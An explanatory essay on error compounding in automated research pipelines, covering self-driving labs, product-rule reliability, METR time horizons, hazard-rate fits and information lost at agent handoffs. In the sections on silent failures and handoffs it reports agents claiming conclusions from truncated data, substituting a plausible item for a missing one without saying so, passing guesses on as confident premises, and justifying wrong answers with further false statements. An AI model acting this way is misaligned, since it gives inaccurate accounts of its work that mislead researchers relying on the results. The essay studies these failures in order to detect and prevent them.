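# Whether Reliable Automated Steps Add Up to a Reliable Automated Research Pipeline

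## What is being chained, and what "reliable" means

Automated research is scientific work done by software and robots instead of people. For a long time it meant single tasks, such as filling plates with liquid or fitting a curve, and a scientist decided what to do with the result. Language models now also work as agents, using software that lets them repeatedly call tools, read the results and choose their next action until the task is done. Some laboratories have also connected robots, instruments and planning software so that one experiment leads to the next. These developments make it possible to join many tasks into a pipeline, a sequence of research stages in which each stage works from the output of earlier ones.

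### From question to report

In a small example from *La Agente Óptima*, Möller, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent which mixture of ethanol and the detergent SDS makes a droplet meet the surface under it at an angle of 65°. This contact angle measures how far a liquid spreads. A flat puddle has a small angle, and a bead that barely touches the surface has one near 180°.

The agent drew on the literature to pick two starting recipes. A second agent wrote the plan as a program that fixed the range of allowed recipes and how to score them. A robotic platform then mixed each recipe and photographed the droplet, and image software found the droplet's outline and returned an angle. An optimiser used all the recipes and angles so far to propose the next recipe. At the end, the agent interpreted the numbers and judged whether those two ingredients could reach 65° at all. A human operator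 approved the work in small increments, so the run was not fully unattended. It still went through the usual stages of question, literature, plan, experiment, analysis and report.

A pair of recipes, a program, a mixed liquid, an image and a growing table of numbers passed between those stages. Each is an intermediate output, meaning anything one stage produces for another to use, and its transfer from one stage, agent or machine to the next is a handoff. The term is useful because a handoff can fail even when the stages on both sides of it work. The droplet platform returned its answers over a shared channel without labels to match each answer to its request. If two experiments had run at once, a correct angle could have been paired with the wrong recipe. The software therefore ran one experiment at a time and compared the returned recipe with the one it had sent.

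These pipelines come in two main kinds. In the first, computational research, everything happens in software. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier systems that arrange literature review, idea generation, experiment design, coding, evaluation and report writing into stages. The paper's own system turns a research goal into a written plan that lists the stages, their dependencies, the tools and outputs they require, the verification points and what to do if something fails. Specialist agents carry out the pieces and return condensed findings to a coordinating agent, which never receives most of the detail.

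A self-driving laboratory also handles physical materials. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a system that uses automation and AI both to run experiments and to select each successive one, without requiring human intervention. This selection distinguishes it from high-throughput experimentation, where robots may run thousands of samples but people usually design the whole set beforehand. Maffettone and colleagues also call for workflow languages that specify how the product of one sub-task connects to the input of the next.

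The kinds differ in two ways that matter later. First, a file can be copied intact and a program can be run again on the same input, whereas a sample can dry out, become contaminated or be used up by the measurement. Second, a self-driving laboratory works in a loop, so a wrong result affects both the report and the choice of which experiments to perform next, and therefore which data exist. The same is true of software agents that revise their plans as results come in, though rerunning them usually takes fewer resources.

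### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call such a system reliable may mean that its runs finish, that repeated runs agree, or that its conclusions are true.

Finishing is the easiest of these to observe and the weakest. *AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a review of autonomous laboratories in orbit and on other planets, distinguishes completing an action from running a valid experiment. A pump can execute its command without anyone knowing how much liquid it delivered, and a spectrometer can return data from the wrong target.

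Agreement between runs is closer to what engineers usually mean by "reliable". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs when an agent attempts one task many times. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately score consistent failure as highly as consistent success because they want to measure reliability separately from capability, and because an operator can plan around failures that fall on the same tasks every time. They also measure other things, including whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. On this formula alone, though, an agent that reaches the same false conclusion in every run scores 1.

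Scientists faced this problem long before AI agents existed. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes reproducibility (consistent results from the same data and code) from replicability (consistent results across studies that each collect their own data). Neither guarantees that a result is true. An unnoticed bug will give the same wrong number each time the code runs. New data help more, but the report compares measurements to arrows on an archery target, which can cluster tightly far from the centre. When the true value is unknown, close agreement may reflect only a consistent bias.

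A case from structural biology shows that an analysis can run to completion and give consistent results while its conclusion is false. Crystallographers work out the shape of a protein by firing X-rays at a protein crystal and computing a map from the resulting pattern of spots. Tiny differences in brightness between paired spots help determine which of two mirror-image maps is correct. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (2009) reports that one laboratory converted its data with an in-house program that swapped the two members of each pair. Every later program still ran. The 2009 analysis deliberately repeated the mistake with two sound data sets, and the usual quality statistics were almost the same as for the correct data. The same happened with a second software package. Rerunning the computation, or switching programs after the conversion step, would therefore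 have reproduced the mirrored map and made it seem more trustworthy.

The laboratory published five papers on two proteins over four years before other researchers exposed the error and the group retracted them. Geoffrey Chang, who led the group, told Gawrylewski of *The Scientist* that he had trusted the program's output, saying, "I didn't question it then." No AI was involved, and people were present at every stage. The finished model's poor fit to the data was a warning sign, but the researchers attributed it to disorder in the crystal and adopted a refinement method that improved the measured fit. So having a person between two stages is not in itself a check, which counts against a simple contrast between careful humans and careless machines.

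Step reliability is the probability that one step gives a correct output when its input is correct. In the droplet case, the step reliability of the imaging is the probability that the measured angle is correct when the right liquid is on the surface. Pipeline reliability is the probability that the final conclusion is correct, not just that the run finishes. Measuring it requires an independent way to check the conclusion, which is often not yet available for new research.

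Two errors can also cancel out and produce a correct conclusion. This is one reason to measure an agent's whole trajectory (the full record of its actions, code, data and logs) instead of only its final result, as *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) advises.

### Loud failures and silent errors

Loud failures, such as a program crash, a stopped robot arm or a failed database connection, cause delays, but nobody bases a conclusion on them. A silent error is a wrong output that raises no alarm, so the next stage uses it as input.

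*Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of a database that holds 10,000 records matching a query but returns only the first 1,000. The agent then reports on "the records". The paper calls a failure silent when the call appears to succeed, the information is not good enough for the task, and neither the user nor the next agent is adequately informed of this. The cap on records may be harmless, and the database's manual may even mention it. It becomes an error at the handoff, when the agent uses a partial list to make a claim about all the records. The paper calls this escalation silent amplification.

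The failure labels in *BixBench3* (2026), a benchmark of computational biology tasks on the scale of a research study, cover both visible and silent failures. If an agent cannot install its software, the analysis stops and the reason is clear. If it confuses the identities of two samples, or analyses fewer samples than the task specified, the analysis may still finish and produce a normal-looking table. *Plausible but Wrong* (2026), a case study of agents in astrophysics, calls the equivalent in code "silent wrong computation", meaning a valid program with a believable but incorrect result.

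Whether a failure is silent depends on whether someone or something checks for it. The same truncated list would be a loud failure in a pipeline that compared the number of records received with the number of matches. A checkpoint is a point where someone or something inspects the work before it continues, and its detection rate is the share of wrong outputs it catches. A gate is a checkpoint that can stop the work or send it back. In a second campaign, on a chemical reaction, Möller and colleagues used a robot with a gate. Its software would not begin any chemistry until a technician on site had certified that the vials were in the right places. If the software had only logged a note about the vials, it would have been a checkpoint but not a gate, and its value would have depended on whether anyone read the log in time.

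### Negative results, invalid measurements and operational faults

Wang and colleagues describe three possible causes of a disappointing number that an automated laboratory system has to tell apart. A valid negative result comes from an experiment that ran properly and was measured soundly but did not produce what the researchers hoped for. Of the three, only this is evidence about the chemistry. An invalid measurement does not support the claim based on it, perhaps because the instrument misread the sample. An operational fault is an equipment failure, such as a blocked line, a failed transfer, or an instrument out of service.

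The distinction matters most for the optimiser. Many self-driving laboratories use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far, predicts the outcomes of untried recipes and the uncertainty of each prediction, and picks the recipe that looks most promising or most informative. Because the model assumes that similar recipes behave similarly, a bad score also lowers its predictions for similar recipes. This is sensible if the score reflects the recipe, but if it reflects a blocked pipe, the optimiser learns to avoid those recipes for a reason unrelated to them.

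This happened in the droplet campaign, where the first version of the program recorded every failed evaluation as an angle of 180°, about as far from the 65° target as possible. One failure was a recipe with 60% ethanol, more than the platform could mix from its stock liquids. The next eight suggestions all had less than 20% ethanol. Two further failures came from recipes with 30 to 36% ethanol, close to the best results at that stage. Those recipes were fine, but a backlight had shifted slightly and the image software could not find the droplet's outline. Both failures still counted in the model as evidence against a promising region. The best droplet of the campaign eventually came from the highest ethanol content the platform could mix.

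The agent spotted the bad convention when it reviewed the results. With the operator's approval, it began treating a failed measurement as missing data. It would retry the same recipe up to twice, and if those attempts also failed, it would log the failure and give the optimiser no score. The impossible recipe needed a different fix. The platform could not make it, so the limits of the search should have excluded it.

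Blaming the equipment for every bad number is also a mistake, because it throws away informative observations, as Wang and colleagues point out. In their example of boiling experiments in orbit, an unstable flow may be the phenomenon under study. The reaction campaign of Möller and colleagues began with a yield of exactly zero, which the analysis software had marked as a pass. That result alone could not show whether no product had formed or the software had missed the product's signal. At the operator's prompting, the agent opened the raw spectrum and found no real peak where the product should have appeared, so the zero was probably genuine.

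Software pipelines have the same problem, but it is harder to see. A model that trains properly but performs badly, a model tested on the wrong file, and a job that ran out of memory can all appear as a zero in the same column of a results table.

### Should good parts make a good whole?

There are decent reasons to expect reliable automated steps to add up to a reliable pipeline. Ordinary science is already a long chain of fallible steps, and it produces a great deal of knowledge. Many errors soon come to light, because a mislabelled column crashes the next script and an absurd value is easy to spot at the next step. Machines can also repeat a step easily and log everything they do, which makes it easier to find a fault and restart from there. Zheng and colleagues argue that AI tools already do very well on isolated scientific problems, but that research as a whole has not changed accordingly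 because people still have to coordinate the tools by hand. If they are right, the parts largely exist and connecting them is an engineering problem.

The same description can support the opposite expectation. Zheng and colleagues assign the human coordinator tasks such as inspecting failures, reconciling conflicting outputs and deciding how each intermediate result should affect the next step. Much of that work is checking, and removing the coordinator removes it unless someone builds it back into the pipeline. Under simple assumptions, the reliabilities of the steps also multiply, so a longer chain is less reliable. Some researchers also doubt that the individual steps are good enough yet. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that larger models and better surrounding software will not close the gap on their own, partly because the published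 record leaves out failed attempts and unwritten laboratory knowledge. That objection is mostly about missing abilities, and it would hold even if every handoff between steps were perfect.

Step reliability describes what a step does with a correct input, but much of the disagreement is about what steps do with incorrect ones. In a pipeline, some inputs will be wrong, and a step may then stop, repair the error, or turn it into a polished output that the next step uses as if it were correct. Two pipelines built from equally reliable steps can differ greatly in how often they reach a true conclusion, depending on which of these their steps tend to do.

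## How errors compound over a long chain

Suppose a pipeline has six stages, each 95% reliable. If the conclusion depends on all six and the stages fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95⁶, or about 73.5%. In general, a chain of n independent steps that each succeed with probability p succeeds with probability pⁿ. Reliability engineers call this product rule Lusser's law.

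| Number of steps | 95% per step | 99% per step | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.5% | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 35.8% | 81.8% | 98.0% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 36.6% | 90.5% |

The droplet experiment has roughly six stages, but each stage is itself a chain of steps. An agent may read dozens of files and run dozens of commands to produce one analysis. A 95% success rate may sound respectable for a whole stage, but if it applied to each command, a hundred-command analysis would almost never come out right.

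### How far a given reliability reaches

The same formula gives the maximum number of steps a chain can have before its chance of success falls below a chosen minimum, s. Setting pᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s)/ln(p). For an even chance of success, a chain can have at most 13 steps at 95% reliability per step, 68 at 99% and 692 at 99.9%. For a 90% chance, the limits fall to 2, 10 and 105 steps.

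In both cases, raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% cuts errors tenfold and makes the chain about ten times longer, even though a test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point. When p is close to 1, ln(p) is almost equal to −(1 − p), the negative of the error rate. The length is therefore roughly a constant (about 0.69 for an even chance of success) divided by the error rate.

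*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that progress that looks slow on short tests could go with exponential growth in the length of task a model can complete. To double the chain it can complete with even odds of success from 64 steps to 128, a model only has to raise its step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%, and the next doubling takes a smaller rise still. Small drops in accuracy shorten the chain just as sharply. If step accuracy falls from 99.9% to 99% on unfamiliar material, the chain the model can complete at the same odds is nine tenths shorter.

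All of this assumes that the conclusion needs every step, the steps fail independently, p stays the same throughout, and nothing corrects an error once it has happened. The first and last assumptions are pessimistic. A literature search can miss a paper that would not have changed the conclusion, and the agent in the droplet campaign found and fixed its own bad scoring rule. Dependence and a changing p are harder to judge because each can raise or lower the result.

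### What dependence alone can do

The usual way to estimate p for a stage is to test that stage on many projects and average the results. Six averages of 95% do not determine how often all six stages succeed on the same project. If every stage fails on the same 5% of projects, perhaps because those projects are hard or their data are bad, then 95% of projects succeed at every stage. If no project fails at more than one stage, each stage fails on a different 5%, and only 70% of projects succeed at every stage. If failures are independent, the figure is 73.5%, close to the bottom of the range.

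For the same averages, then, failures that cluster make a pipeline more reliable than the product rule predicts. The range also widens with length. For twenty steps at 95%, the share of projects on which everything goes right could be anything from zero to 95%, while independence gives 36%. (Reliabilities measured only on projects where every earlier stage had succeeded would multiply exactly, whatever the dependence, but people rarely have those numbers.)

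Some evidence suggests that agents' failures cluster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an older benchmark of retail tasks on which GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on a single attempt and succeeded on all of eight attempts 25% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been 2%.

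These figures come from repeated attempts at one task, not successive steps of one project, so they are only indirect evidence about pipelines. They suggest that much of the failure comes from the task itself, either its difficulty or an ambiguity in its wording. A cause like that could easily affect several stages of a pipeline at once.

### Errors that follow errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether p stays constant. This is usually hard to measure on long tasks, because a model may fail by choosing a bad plan or lacking a fact, and either can look like accumulated slips. In their task, the prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number, and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied the facts and the sequence of words supplied the plan, so the task tested only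 execution.

The experiment tested seven open models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Even so, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of remaining error-free within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns. Larger models stayed above that threshold longer than smaller ones even where both were nearly perfect at the start, so a test of single steps would have missed most of the difference between them.

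Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting an update as correct if the model added the right amount, even to a wrong total. This accuracy fell over successive turns, possibly because the conversation had become long or because the model could see its own earlier mistakes. To separate the two explanations, they rewrote the history to include false past answers at a chosen rate and measured accuracy at turn 100.

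Both effects were real. With no errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting value, which suggests that length itself lowers accuracy. With more errors in the history, accuracy fell further, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. The paper's explanation is that language models learn to produce likely continuations of text, and after a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

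Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but their accuracy still dropped as the share of errors in the history rose. Asking models to write out their steps before answering did not remove this effect. It disappeared in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Qwen3 models in this reasoning mode were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Deleting old turns from the conversation also helped the models that did not reason, though this only works when the latest state contains everything required for the next step.

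Telling a model to recheck its previous total on every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the rechecking filled up their context and they failed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the recheck.

Self-conditioning cannot cause the first mistake in a chain, because until then the history contains no errors to imitate. If any single error ruins the result, the result is already ruined by the time self-conditioning begins. After the first mistake, self-conditioning makes further errors more likely and recovery less likely. This matters a great deal for research agents, which often could recover from an early mistake, and for anyone who has to find and fix the errors.

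Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps the models could do in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add up more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, when 80% of the totals had to be correct. By the formula above, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models are all from 2025, and newer ones presumably do better.

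Adding numbers is also very different from doing research. Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks, using existing notes on why each run had failed, and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled it. They acknowledge that the correctness of a step is subjective in such tasks. An agent that repeats a bad search may be imitating its own history, or it may lack a better approach.

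### Repeated attempts at longer and longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues measured the decline on more varied work. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and grouped them by how long a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs. In the simpler harness, the average success rates from the shortest group to the longest were 76.3%, 59.8%, 50.5% and 52.1%.

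The averages combine kinds of work with very different results. On a partial-credit score, which is the weighted share of subtasks completed, software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person most of an hour may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The product rule would predict a steeper decline for software, since n is the number of steps rather than the number of minutes.

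The paper goes further and concludes that reliability falls faster than pⁿ. Its test treats tasks in the second group as twice as long as the short ones and tasks in the third group as four times as long, so a model that solves a share p of the short tasks should solve p² of the second group and p⁴ of the third. In two of its examples, Mistral Nemo solved 12.1% of the second group instead of the predicted 28.6%, and Qwen3 30B solved 22.2% of the third group instead of the predicted 33.0%.

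But when the same calculation is applied to all ten models, eight did better than p⁴ in the third group, some by small margins. DeepSeek V3, for example, had a predicted success rate of 74% and an actual rate of 84.8%. The multipliers of two and four are also very low, since by the paper's own time bands a two-hour task is at least 24 times as long as any task in the shortest group. With an exponent of 24, DeepSeek V3's 92.9% on short tasks would imply 17% on the longest ones, but the model solved 79.8% of them. Whether these data show decay faster or slower than pⁿ depends almost entirely on what counts as a step.

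The proposed mechanism is doubtful too. Khanal and colleagues suggest that errors are positively correlated, because an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. But if one error is enough to fail the task, further errors make no difference, and clustered errors raise the chance of a run with no errors. Success would fall faster than pⁿ only if longer tasks contained harder steps or the agent got worse before its first error. One of the paper's results suggests harder steps. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it had completed even the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest, and errors accumulating across subtasks cannot explain those failures.

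The paper recommends breaking long tasks into short ones and restarting the agent for each. It estimates that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success on the longest tasks from 79.8% towards its short-task rate of 92.9%. But by the product rule, four pieces that each succeed 92.9% of the time would all succeed only 74% of the time, which is worse than the 79.8% for the undivided task. Dividing a task does not by itself make the chain more reliable, but it helps if each piece is checked and repeated when it fails.

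In the other harness, agents could write notes to themselves, which appeared on every later turn to help them keep track of long tasks. The notes did not improve any model's partial-credit score on the two longer groups, and they lowered Kimi K2.5's by 0.14, perhaps because writing and rereading them used up steps and space.

### METR's time horizons

METR has the best-known measurements of how success changes with task length. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks several times. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%. Both horizons are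 measured in human working time, and agents usually take much less time on the same tasks.

In a January release with 228 tasks, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5 and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 and about every 89 days since 2024. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 11 hours 59 minutes.

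*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, gives the newest measurements and uses much longer tasks than before. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

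The 80% horizons are far shorter. Claude Opus 4.6's was a little over an hour, compared with 12 hours at 50%. METR does not report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The missing figure matters to pipeline designers because even a six-stage chain needs about 98% reliability at each stage to reach 90% overall.

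The estimates are also quite uncertain, especially for the strongest models. Opus 4.5's estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes had an interval from under 3 hours to over 12. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. From May, METR warned on its page that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The trend is much more certain than any single horizon. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human times included, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times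 could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The horizons may not carry over to research, because METR chose self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and a stage in a research pipeline often has neither. The November update added some tasks that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In June, METR (2026) had concluded that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, the model had chosen poor measures of success and given weight to the wrong information.

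*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use on their own internal work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is too large to ignore, but part of it may come from the conversion, because the extrapolations rest on a general index of benchmark scores and not on direct METR measurements of the same models.

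### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent may have the same chance of a fatal error in every minute of a task, counting in minutes of human working time. In survival analysis, which studies how long things last before they fail, this is called a constant hazard rate. Radioactive atoms also have a constant hazard rate, and the agent's 50% horizon would be its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task would then have a 25% chance of completing a sixteen-hour one, because it would have to get through two eight-hour stretches without a fatal error.

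This is the product rule applied to minutes instead of steps, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. In Ord's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was 59 minutes, so its 80% horizon should have been about 19. METR's estimate was 15, which is close given the noise. Ord found that the constant-hazard curve fitted the models about as well as METR's logistic curve, although it has one adjustable number and METR's has two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many necessary subtasks and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

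The human results fit a constant hazard rate less well. People in METR's data had about a 50% success rate at an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate would leave them with about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting their earlier failures, but also pointed out a more mundane explanation. The human curve pools people of different ability, so even if each person had a constant hazard rate, the weaker ones would drop out of the successes first and the combined curve would flatten.

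Hamilton (2026) then fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution, a more flexible curve with an extra parameter, κ, that sets how the hazard rate changes during a task. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power (t/T)^κ. When κ is 1, this is Ord's constant hazard. The hazard rises during the task when κ is above 1 and falls when κ is below 1. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for humans. Stronger models had a lower hazard overall, but their κ was not noticeably different.

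In February 2026, Ord accepted this and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord was persuaded more by κ being significantly below 1 for every model than by the better fit, since an extra adjustable number always improves the fit. Ord takes 0.6 as a typical value of κ for agents. The table shows what these curves imply for three workers who all have a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

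| Hazard as the task goes on | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 24-hour task | Success on a 120-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (κ = 1) | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 25% | 0.1% |
| Falling, typical agent (κ = 0.6) | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 35% | 6% |
| Falling faster, human (κ = 0.37) | 34 minutes | half a second | 41% | 20% |

Compared with a constant hazard rate, a falling one predicts more success on very long tasks but less on short ones, where pipelines mostly need high reliability. The 99% column deserves little trust, though, and its half-second figure for humans is absurd. METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull (Hamilton found that each curve fit better for seven models), yet Ord notes that the logistic gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long. Hamilton estimates that telling the two apart at such high success rates would take more than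 10,000 to 20,000 easy tasks.

### Does the hazard really fall?

METR's data record only whether each attempt succeeded or failed, and the curves compare different tasks of different lengths. The data therefore don't show agents failing less often as they work through a task, although the word "hazard" suggests that someone observed this. A curve with κ below 1 could mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, but other things would produce the same curve.

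A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also make the hazard rate fall, as Ord noted in the original paper. Suppose half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure at every step and the other half a 20% risk. The average risk on the first step is 10.5%. After ten steps, about 90% of the attempts at the easy tasks are still going, but only 11% of the attempts at the hard ones, so the average risk among the remaining attempts is about 3%. The hazard rate has fallen by more than two thirds, even though the agents are no more reliable on either kind of task.

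METR's March note reports that models occasionally fail tasks that should take a person only moments, and that these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now be steeper. Errors in the human times should flatten the curve similarly, and METR estimates that a single person's time is within a factor of three of the true value only about 80% of the time. Both effects would tend to lower κ regardless of what agents do during a task.

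Human minutes may also be the wrong measure of a task's length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If an agent does 30-minute tasks about as well as 2-minute ones, the longer tasks probably don't contain many more places where it can go wrong, which is consistent with the product rule.

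The experiment by Sinha and colleagues avoids these problems because every step was the same and the researchers could see exactly when a model failed. The hazard rose, at least for models that did not reason before answering. Even after a history with no errors, their accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. The very large models showed almost none of this decline over 100 turns. The two findings can both be true, because repeating one operation in an ever longer conversation differs from working through a real project, where the early stages often contain the decisions most likely to be wrong.

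Whether a pipeline should hand work to new agents depends partly on which explanation of the falling hazard is right. If an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, then using a fresh agent at every stage brings back the high early risk each time, and a chain of specialists could do worse than one agent that completes the whole project. If the hazard falls because the data mix easy tasks with hard ones, a fresh agent adds no such risk and avoids the errors accumulated in the previous agent's history. Telling these explanations apart would require trajectories that show the step at which each run first went wrong, because pass rates on whole tasks don't include that information.

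## What is lost when one stage hands over to the next

A new agent starts without the errors in the last agent's history, but it also lacks most of the information that agent had. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) weighs that loss against the benefit of a shorter context.

The paper calls this loss a handoff tax. It compares the success rate of the same work when started from a summary of the earlier stages and when started from their full record. The tax is the difference between the negative logarithms of the two rates, after removing the effect of text length. If the corrected success rates are 80% and 90%, the tax is ln(0.9/0.8), or about 0.12. Each such handoff multiplies the chance of success by 0.89, and five of them cut it to 55% of what it would have been. The paper assumes that the tax is never negative, since a summary should not beat the full record once length is accounted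 for. A handoff then helps only if the benefit of having less text outweighs the loss of information.

### How a sound finding becomes a wrong input

Suppose a literature agent looks up how much heat an enzyme tolerates so that a planning agent can design an experiment. It finds the right paper, which reports that the enzyme lost half its activity within ten minutes at about 52 °C in one preliminary run. The literature agent passes on only "maximum temperature: 52". The planning agent then designs an experiment that would be sensible if the enzyme worked at 52 °C.

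The search and the planning were both good, but the number changed meaning between them. The paper reported that half of the enzyme had stopped working at about 52 °C, with the caveat that this came from a single preliminary run. The planner needed the highest temperature at which the enzyme still works, but it was given 52 and used it as an exact setting. The caveat and the unit were both lost, and a machine set to Fahrenheit would run the experiment at 11 °C.

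An index can change meaning in the same way. If one program numbers samples from 0 and the next numbers them from 1, each result can be assigned to the sample next to the correct one without either program crashing. The swapped pairs in the retracted protein structures were a similar error.

Caveats seem especially likely to be lost in a handoff. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 short office transcripts that mixed facts the next agent needed with remarks limiting how it could use them. Most remarks concerned privacy, but 14 of the 72 were hedges such as "probably" or "not confirmed". Three language models wrote the handoffs, and another model scored how well each item survived, from 0 for absent to 1 for intact. In ordinary handoffs, the facts averaged at least 0.98 and the remarks 0.88 to 0.95. When the handoff was limited to one sentence of 25 words,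 the facts still averaged at least 0.97, but the remarks fell to between 0.56 and 0.69. The models dropped 25% to 39% of the remarks entirely and none of the facts.

A 25-word limit is harsh, and GPT-5-mini still scored 0.92 on the remarks with a limit of 40. The cause is also unclear. Wang and colleagues suspected that models treat such remarks as commentary, but labelling them as instructions made no reliable difference.

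*AgentAsk* (2025) sorted 824 annotated handoff errors into four types. Damaged intermediate results made up 36.8%, missing content 29.1%, ambiguous references 27.3%, and work sent to an unsuitable agent 6.8%. A longer summary would help with missing content, but not necessarily with the other three.

A receiving agent may also fill a gap on its own. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), which examined 900 agent runs, describes models guessing how a database was organised instead of checking, and replacing a missing item with a plausible alternative. In a research pipeline, an agent asked for data on a cell line that the database lacks could return data on a similar one. Even a correct analysis of that data would then be about the wrong cell line.

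*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how one agent's guess becomes the next agent's premise. The first agent has to commit to something, such as a search query or an extracted value, while it is still uncertain, and it passes on the choice without the uncertainty. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a case in which the later stages of a pipeline settled on a confident probability without checking whether the earlier stages had supplied any real evidence. This resembles the "hallucination snowball" experiment, in which models justified their own wrong answers with further false statements, but here the first error comes from another agent.

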